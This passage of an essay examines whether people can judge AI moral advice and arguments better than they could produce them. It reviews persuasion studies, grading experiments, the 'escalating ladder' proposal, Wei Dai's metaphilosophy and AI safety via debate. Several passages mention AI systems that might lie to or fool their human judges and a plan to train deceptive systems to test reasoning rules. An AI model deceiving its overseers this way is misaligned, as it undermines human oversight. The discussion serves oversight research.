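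We would also need to know how the same readers responded to bad arguments. A historian would have the best chance of learning this from the records of debating societies and prize juries, where the same people regularly judged arguments on both sides.

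## AI moral advice judged by people

Psychologists can choose which arguments people read, so they don't have to rely on an archive having preserved both good and bad ones. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways and kept three answers that argued for the sacrifice and three that argued against it.

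### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

Each participant read one of the six answers and then judged either the footbridge case or the trolley case. In both cases, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it. In the footbridge case, the majority view depended on which argument people had read. The advice had almost the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor".

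Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 Americans but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and which side the advice supported. People who paid less attention were probably less affected by the advice, so the effect on the whole group may be smaller.

This experiment measures whether people accept advice. Unlike the lessons on factory-farmed meat, it must have included some bad advice, because opposite answers to the same question can't both be right. But because every participant received advice, the gap between the groups could mean either that people followed whatever they read, or that the good advice persuaded its readers and the bad advice didn't change its readers' opinions. People would respond in the second way if they could tell good advice from bad.

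The participants' own reports make this second reading less likely. Of those analysed, 80% said they would have given the same answer without advice, yet the answer they thought they would have given depended on which advice they had read. Someone who has changed her mind for a good reason can usually say that she has changed it. The participants also thought other people were more easily swayed than they were, since only 67% thought that others would have given the same answer without advice.

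The same three researchers published a follow-up in 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They gave some people advice with supporting arguments and others only the recommendation, and people followed the bare recommendation just as readily. So checking the reasons is probably not why people follow the advice. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma.

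Training in ethics may not prevent AI advice from swaying people's moral judgments. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on a military dilemma, reports that cadets' judgments were also changeable, even though their education included ethical decision-making. The study does not establish whether the cadets had come to trust the adviser on moral questions or were just open to influence.

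*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's answers to two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It adds that if a model picks up its users' moral leanings and advises them accordingly, it is likely to reinforce those leanings. Agreement between people and the model would then be poor evidence that either was right.

### Ratings of quality

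Other experimenters have measured how good AI moral advice seems to people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. Before they knew that a computer was involved, the participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they later guessed which passages GPT-4 had written, they did better than chance, possibly because those passages seemed better.

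Both passages in one pair say that a man was wrong to rob a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. The student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 cites the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Readers may reasonably prefer the second explanation, but the study did not ask them to judge an equally fluent defence of the robbery.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. Even the correctness rating measures perceived quality, because it records which advice people thought was correct.

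Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that the two sets of advice would read alike. Their first raters were 100 people from a survey website, 69 business students, and 17 experts, who were academics and clergy. None of the raters knew who had written which advice.

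Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Raters who compared the two directly preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 experts made this comparison, too few to rule out chance.

In the main experiment, with 642 people, one group saw only the dilemmas and said they would rather hear from an AI system than a human expert in 27% of cases. A second group read advice from both, with the authors' names, and found the AI advice more useful in 47% of cases. A third group read the same advice without the names and found the AI advice more useful in 54% of cases. The first two groups answered differently worded questions, so reading the advice may not explain the whole rise from 27% to 47%. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so some readers must have judged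 it partly by its author.

In four dilemmas, by contrast, people liked the AI option less after reading it, including one about moving unattended beach gear. Meincke and colleagues noticed that in these cases Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, whereas GPT-4 was more abstract. People seem to value a definite answer, even though it can be wrong. Confidence may mislead them similarly. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that displaying confidence and emotion makes a language model seem more human, particularly when it gives moral advice.

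All these ratings are of older models. Newer ones probably write better advice, and people would probably rate it higher, but higher ratings wouldn't show that anyone could tell when the advice was bad.

### Why persuasiveness matters

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

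They may have won by giving better reasons, in which case the people who agreed with them may have recognised something true. But a canvasser can also raise money for a bad charity, and an example chosen to move a particular listener can support a false conclusion just as easily.

A very persuasive writer may win agreement for both sound and unsound arguments. The checker who accepted 70% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones might accept 95% and 94% if a skilled enough system wrote them. We could then learn almost nothing from her agreement about whether an argument was sound.

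When a clumsy writer convinces people, the argument itself is probably part of the reason. We can't assume the same of an exceptionally persuasive writer without knowing how often that writer also convinces people of false claims. None of the rating studies measured this, so their results can't show that people recognised good moral advice.

### What graders can agree on

People might judge moral reasoning better if they assessed each part separately. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had graders compare pairs of answers to moral dilemmas on five questions: which answer better identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, combined them into a conclusion, and noticed what further information would help.

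In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, 590 graders read answers to dilemmas from earlier research. The six AI models did at least as well as members of the public on every question. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new dilemmas that mixed important facts with irrelevant ones, and recruited 586 graders. This time, three of the models did worse than the public at picking out the important facts.

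The differences were fairly small. Based on scores for identifying relevant features, GPT-4o had about a 58% chance of beating the public's answer in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 41% chance in the second. Style may account for some of the differences, because the researchers did not make the answers sound alike.

The second experiment also included answers by professional moral philosophers, and the graders did not rate these higher than the public's answers on any question. Training in philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or ordinary graders may not notice how it helps. The researchers picked the best of several answers from each group, which may have hidden a difference between typical philosophers and typical members of the public.

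The graders agreed only a little more than chance would predict. Eight or nine people judged each pair on each question, and on average about 73% of them chose the same winner as the majority. If they had all tossed coins, the average would still have been about 64%, because a small group rarely splits evenly.

People agree much more about verdicts than about the reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people answer each of 500 short moral questions from an existing test. Pairs of respondents gave the same verdict about 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict at almost the same rate.

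On three of the five kinds of question, people and models also picked their reasons from a list. Some lists allowed only one reason, and others allowed several principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. For lists that allowed several, the overlap is the number of principles both chose divided by the number that either chose. If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third.

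| What they had to explain | Measure | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone deserves the treatment they expect | Same choice | 73% | 65% |
| What is right or wrong with an excuse | Same choice | 63% | 54% |
| Which principles make an act wrong | Overlap | 42% | 35% |
| Which principles bear on an excuse | Overlap | 27% | 24% |

Overlap can be low without anyone being mistaken, because an act can be both harmful and dishonest. But Machidon and colleagues found a pattern in how the models differed from people. In one question, a driver says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since a thief owes the toll like anybody else. Every model called it morally wrong, which is true of stealing the car but doesn't explain why the excuse fails.

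Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreeing with people's verdicts isn't the same as sharing their moral reasons. The table supports this, but it also shows that people share one another's reasons only a little more than they share the models'. All five respondents had a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might agree even less.

### Mature language

Sophisticated moral vocabulary is another poor guide. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to acting on universal principles. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 language models and had other models assign each answer to a stage. The rating models put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, which only about 20% of people reach.

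The answers also sounded similar across dilemmas. The average stage ranged from 5.28, for a dilemma about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem. A reader who takes talk of human dignity as a sign of a good argument would therefore find that sign in nearly everything the models write.

In most models the stated reasons fitted the choice, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling, and found it most often in mid-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout. The finding is open to doubt because it isn't clear that a choice has a stage at all. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and two people at the same stage can make opposite choices. Also, no human graders checked the classifications behind the main results, so the judges may share the models' bias toward elevated language.

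### Reasonableness instead of right answers

Because graders disagree so much about reasons and the right verdict is often disputed, some researchers would stop looking for right answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52, researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference, such as the answers of paid online workers. Only ten papers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave actually led to its verdict.

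Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no single answer to compare a model's answer with. They propose assessing instead whether the model is a reasonable agent, meaning one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

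Treating similar cases alike is the easiest of these to check, because a tester can describe the same case in different words and compare the answers. The others need more moral judgment from the tester, who has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate. Relying on the tester's judgment might work well for keeping bad advice away from users, but it would work badly for recognising a new moral insight, which may at first seem unreasonable to almost everyone. A tester in 1785, for example, would probably have judged Bentham's conclusion about sex between men unacceptable.

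Scoring the quality of reasoning has a similar weakness. Neuman and colleagues audited seven models for analytic quality, breadth, depth, consistency and decisiveness. A thorough and confident argument from a false premise could score highly on all five.

Snoswell and colleagues also hope to train a program to recognise good moral reasoning and then use it to train better reasoners. They assume that generating an answer is harder than verifying one and cite a textbook on computational complexity. Wentworth's objection to arguing from P versus NP applies here too.

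### The experiment still to do

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, came closest to testing whether people can tell good moral arguments from bad ones. They used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to write moral dilemmas, precepts that might apply to them, and pairs of opposing arguments. In one dilemma, a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to die, and the precept is to uphold the sanctity of life. The two arguments in each pair both sound plausible, but they can't both be right, because one claims the action satisfies the precept and the other claims it doesn't.

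Judges from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education marked the arguments correct or incorrect. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their marks were the only answer key, so there was no way to tell how often they were wrong. They judged only whether an action fitted a precept, as one might check that telling the murderer the friend has left would be a lie. They did not judge whether the precept was true.

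Galatolo and colleagues then tested AI models on the same material. One version of Google's Gemma 3 agreed with the human judges on 67% of these arguments, but 98% of the arguments it wrote itself passed. This seems to reverse the usual assumption that checking is easier than writing. However, another program marked Gemma's arguments, and that program had matched the human judges only 75% of the time. Writing was also easier in one respect, since Gemma could argue for whichever side it found more plausible, while half the job of judging was to resist a plausible argument for the wrong side.

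A better experiment would use arguments in which the experimenter had planted flaws. Suppose an AI system writes two versions of an argument that people in rich countries should give away a tenth of their income. Both start from the premise that we should prevent great suffering when doing so takes little sacrifice. In the first version, the AI adds the premise that giving a tenth would be a small sacrifice for most of these people. In the second, it claims that giving each pound would be a small sacrifice for them, and infers that giving the whole tenth would be too. That inference is invalid because many small sacrifices can add up to a large one. The first version may have other flaws, but it doesn't have this one.

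The two versions should be equally long and well written, which separate readers could confirm before the experiment. One system could also write both as persuasively as it can, so that its persuasive skill wouldn't favour the better version. Each participant would see only one version. Some arguments should have popular conclusions and others unpopular ones, so that people couldn't do well by rejecting every conclusion they disliked.

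To test whether people can check an argument they could not have discovered, the experimenter would first ask them for their best argument on the question. Only people who failed to produce a comparable argument would count. They would then read either the sound or the flawed version, say whether the argument was good, and point to any step they rejected. Asking for the step matters because someone might reject the flawed version only because she dislikes charities, without having found the flaw.

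The experimenter would need only about 350 independent judgments of each version, or 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 60%. Krügel and colleagues analysed slightly more than 700.

Planting logical errors in an argument would test only whether people can spot invalid reasoning. An experimenter could test whether they recognise a false moral premise by hiding one that nearly everyone rejects when they see it alone, such as that a promise stops binding once breaking it is profitable. This would show whether polished writing makes people overlook a premise they would otherwise reject. The test assumes that nearly everyone is right about promises. It wouldn't work for a disputed premise, such as that animals' suffering matters as much as ours, because people don't agree on whether it is true.

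## Using philosophers to grade AI systems better than themselves

An experimenter can plant a flaw in an argument only if she understands it well enough to know where it would go wrong. If an AI system reasoned about ethics better than any philosopher, perhaps nobody would understand its arguments that well. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests how people might build such a system anyway. He wrote the post as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

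Bentham's Bulldog calls one of his proposals the escalating ladder. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers would modify the systems until they were somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusion, much as a Kantian professor can give a high mark to a student's defence of utilitarianism. But Bentham's Bulldog allows that some conclusions, such as that the Earth is flat, are so wrong that the reasoning behind them must be bad.

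### Recognising Parfit

This approach works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog says it is easier to know that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to match him. One of Forethought's readers replied that the general claim was not at all obvious.

The example is partly convincing. Someone reading Parfit on population size can see that the paradox is original, that the steps are clear and that he has answered objections she hadn't thought of. But she can see all this without knowing which of the conflicting beliefs is false, so she has recognised his skill without verifying a moral conclusion. She has also had help from other philosophers, who have praised his work for forty years.

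The graders would have a harder job, since they would have to rank systems that were all better than they were. A weak chess player probably couldn't tell which of two grandmasters was stronger from a few moves by each, but she can look up their results, and philosophers have no such results to look up.

Bentham's Bulldog worries that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case more skill would not lead to agreement. He also worries that, at some level of skill, recognising good philosophy may stop being easier than doing it. He answers that enough competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, so enough competence in philosophy may let them see which moral theories are true. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important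 moral questions, by whatever method.

The comparison with biology is less reassuring because skilled philosophers disagree so much. Most respondents who chose a single general theory of ethics in the PhilPapers survey must have chosen a wrong one, and many of them are presumably very good at philosophy by their colleagues' standards. Grading AI systems by the same standards might produce brilliant defenders of each theory.

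### How errors build up

Suppose the ladder has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of producing a generation that really is better at philosophy. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

For a 90% chance of getting through all ten, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

The process can recover from a failed step if a later generation notices the mistake, but that generation might inherit the mistake instead. If the first philosophers slightly overrate arguments that draw many fine distinctions, they will select systems that draw too many. Those systems may then overrate such arguments when they grade their successors.

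Even a successful step may achieve less than the grades suggest. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse what happens when developers make N versions of something and keep the one with the highest grade. Let ρ be the correlation between grades and true quality, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. If both follow bell curves and have the usual joint distribution, then

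expected true quality of the winner = ρ × expected grade of the winner.

With 100 versions, the winner's grade will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.5, its true quality will be only about 1.25 above. Suppose grading gets harder at each step of the ladder, so that ρ halves each time while everything else stays the same. The true gains are then about 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2.5. But every winner's grade would still be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the grades would not show that progress had nearly stopped.

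In one experiment, Reddy and Karmakar had a simple model judge short computer programs by surface features, without running them. A program picked at random passed about 8% of its tests. When they ran 2,048 programs and kept the best one, it passed 83%. When the judge chose instead, the winner's real performance improved until there were about 512 programs to choose from, then fell to 10% at 2,048, even though the judge's scores kept rising. In a larger experiment, real performance levelled off instead of falling. These are small tests on toy problems. Reddy and Karmakar could check the judge's choices by running the programs, but moral arguments can't be checked that way.

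Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several families of systems and trusting them where they agree. This would catch mistakes that only one family makes. It would work less well against mistakes in the human writing that all of them learned from, because the families would tend to share those mistakes.

### Choosing methods by their record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may be one he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several extremely capable AI systems that reason by different rules. For example, one might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and another on simple general theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas like mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performer about ethics.

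In Shulman's version, which he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, developers would write rules of good reasoning in ordinary language, and an AI model would judge whether each piece of reasoning followed them. One rule might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side. Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a long enough list could contain the answers. Testers would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the system could no longer do both.

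Shulman argues from the history of science that changing the rules can matter a great deal. Only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results, so researchers gain nothing by searching their data for something striking. He says those studies hold up about as well as they should. To see whether good rules also help with questions the evidence does not settle, he suggests giving a system only what people knew in 1900 and asking it to anticipate quantum mechanics.

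But a rule can work well on checkable questions for a reason that doesn't apply in ethics. Suppose the winning system trusts simple theories over intuitions about particular cases. That policy works well in physics, where many people feel sure that a heavy ball must fall much faster than a light one. In the transplant case, the same policy might lead the system to keep the principle of saving the most lives and conclude that the surgeon should kill her patient. We learned to distrust the intuition about the balls by dropping them, but nothing comparable has shown that the intuition about the surgeon is wrong.

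Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. He hopes that very capable systems would have better intuitions, since they might not share human failings such as the inability to picture large numbers. In the comments on Forethought's website, a reader objected that we should also ask whether the rules are plausible in themselves, not just extrapolate from checkable questions. The reply was that developers could also test the systems on moral questions whose answers we are confident of. The reader said this left open how we decide which answers to call right, which is the problem Cummins raised when he asked for a way to test intuitions as we test a telescope.

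Shulman's proposal seems most useful where a moral dispute depends on bad factual claims or bad logic. One of his examples is the old argument that a profession should exclude women because women do not want to enter it. If women did not want to enter it, there would be no need to exclude them. A system with good rules could detect this flaw without any view about women's rights.

### A process that keeps revising its answer

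Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that people understand philosophy well enough to know when they have finished doing it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he compares philosophy to an imaginary computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints its answer and stops, this machine can change what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many changes and its last answer is correct, even if it never stops running.

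Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can. To determine whether a program ever halts, it prints "no" and starts running the program. If the program halts, the machine changes its answer to "yes". It makes at most one change, and its final answer is always right. But while the answer is still "no", someone watching cannot tell whether it is final.

Wei Dai thinks philosophy looks a lot like this, because people keep changing their minds as they meet new arguments. They might already have the right answer to a moral question but be unable to know that no later argument should change it. He contrasts this with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute, perhaps after a round or two of corrections. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question.

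The same essay contains an objection to the ladder, though Wei Dai wrote it seven years earlier. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state of mind that changes how a person does the other two. He thinks it might work to train a model to do only the evaluating and then search for the arguments it rates most highly, but he sees no reason to be confident that leaving out the other parts is safe.

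Such a model could miss a change in standards like the one that followed Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Many readers began to ask of any policy whether it would change which people are born, and they judged older arguments differently as a result. A model trained in 1980 to grade as philosophers would have might have reproduced their standards very accurately without learning how those standards were about to improve.

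A commenter on the essay suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human reasoners. Wei Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought of yet, so nobody would have tested for them.

He returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, in which they discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science, and whether good institutions could make philosophical agreement unnecessary. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, Wei Dai argues that AI systems are even more skewed than people towards short tasks with easily checked results, and are worse than people at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog is a little more positive,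 placing current models below doctoral students but above most undergraduates.

### Chess moves and the moons of Neptune

In an online discussion of Wei Dai's view, one participant compared philosophy to chess. Confirming that a move is the best is no easier than finding it, because both require considering the opponent's replies, your answers to those replies, and so on. Philosophy may be similar if a good argument is one that has an answer to every objection, and an answer to every objection to that answer.

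A critic replied that if the only support for a claim is that somebody has tried all the alternatives, it isn't very useful knowledge, because nobody can generalise from it. He challenged the others to name useful knowledge that is no easier to verify than it was to acquire.

Someone gave the example of photographs of Neptune's moons, which nobody could check without sending another space probe. Another example was history, since many facts were easy to establish when people wrote them down but are now impossible to confirm. The critic accepted such time-sensitive facts as valid examples. But he said we don't need new photographs of Neptune's moons, because telescopes and the laws of physics provide cheaper ways to check what the probe found. The reply was that we can trust the probe's pictures because a probe can't try to fool us, whereas an AI system might have a motive to.

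The critic seems right that most scientific knowledge is easier to check than it was to discover. But his challenge asks for *existing* useful knowledge, and people may have accumulated so little agreed knowledge in ethics partly because moral claims are hard to check. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about problems in NP, which by definition have easily checked solutions. The comparison with chess also fits at least one kind of moral claim, that a general principle has no counterexamples, since confirming it could mean considering every case.

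### Debate between AI systems

A chess player can learn a lot about a move by watching two strong players argue about it, without examining every possible game. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes checking AI systems in a similar way. Two systems defend different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. The researchers hope that it will be harder for a system to lie than to expose its opponent's lie.

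Suppose two AI systems are asked whether 8,633 is prime. One says yes, and the other says that it equals 89 × 97. The judge can check the second answer by multiplying the factors, without having to find them herself.

Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. If each statement has ten possible replies and a debate lasts six turns, there are a million possible debates, but the judge reads only one, which is enough when both sides argue as well as possible. Irving and colleagues showed that under ideal conditions, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

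One of the ideal conditions is that the judge gets the last step right. In the debate about 8,633, the last step is a multiplication. In a debate about the transplant case, one system might say that the surgeon must not use her patient as a mere means, and the other that this doesn't matter when five lives are at stake. Many turns of debate may make their disagreement very clear, but the judge still has to settle it by her own intuition.

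In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell pointed out that the method depends on how real people judge debates. They proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, on questions where the experimenter can check whether the judge was right.

Later experiments on questions with known answers were mostly encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges about stories they had not read, while two AI systems that had read the stories argued for different answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate helped most clearly when, as here, the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information, the results were mixed.

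Many moral disputes are of the second kind. Debate might have helped Peter, who failed to notice that an applicant was ignoring the women in the house. It would probably have helped Dawn less. She knew all the facts when she told Fred where to find her friend, but she gave honesty too much weight.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gives another reason for caution about debate. To measure whether judges find the truth, experimenters have to assign one debater a wrong answer. AI systems tend to argue less persuasively for an answer they have been assigned against the evidence, and sometimes they concede. Debate may therefore succeed partly because the debater assigned the wrong answer argues weakly. On a disputed moral question, experimenters don't know which side is wrong, so they can't count how often the judge is right.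 Debate does have one advantage over a single persuasive adviser, because the judge also hears from an equally persuasive opponent. But that helps the judge only if the truth is at least as easy to argue convincingly as the mistake.

### Grading the defence

Henselmans and colleagues tried to grade models without relying on right answers, by judging how well each model could defend whatever verdict it gave. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas in which neither choice was clearly better. After a model answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the kind of argument it had used and asked it the standard critical questions for that kind. For an argument about consequences, for instance, a natural question is how likely those consequences are. The model replied, and then Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged whether its claims were reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

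The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases about whether a defence had failed. But only 18% of defences failed, so even two judges who each marked 18% of defences as failures at random would agree about 70% of the time. Both judges were among the nine models they graded. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate, at 1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 55%.

Outright contradictions were rare. Most of the failed defences failed because the model became more tentative under questioning and qualified what it had said. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not distinguish a model that evades a question from one that rightly concedes a point. Developers who used such scores to select systems for the ladder could end up with systems that never back down, even though narrowing a claim after a good objection usually improves it.

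For the eight models whose reasoning they could examine, they also compared each visible answer with the reasoning that came before it. For every model, the two used different kinds of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the answers as in the reasoning. A philosopher who graded only the answers would therefore sometimes grade reasons that may have had little to do with the verdict.

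Henselmans and colleagues intended this test to be one that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both do well on. They suggest using it as a minimum standard, which would catch defences that contradict themselves or rest on plainly false claims. That would be a useful first step, but the graders would still have to choose between the defences that passed.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic has considered what its models should do if they surpass the people who grade them. Its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic writes there that if Claude comes to see further and more truly than people do, it hopes Claude will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each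 other, much as Rawls recommended.

Anthropic combines this with a strong default towards conventional behaviour. Claude may reach unusual moral conclusions when thinking a question through, but it should not normally act on them. It should treat a serious conflict with values that most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems, and Callicles could have defended himself in the same way.

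The same rule would have counted against Bentham's conclusion about sex between men in 1785. A model that followed the rule could still have set out his argument for anyone who asked and left them to judge it. This division of labour seems reasonable while nobody can verify which unusual conclusions are insights, but it means a true one would have no effect until enough people had accepted it.

Much then depends on how Claude persuades the philosophers. Anthropic rules out manipulation, and suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This would exclude flattery and hidden pressure, but not an unsound argument that Claude offered openly and in good faith.
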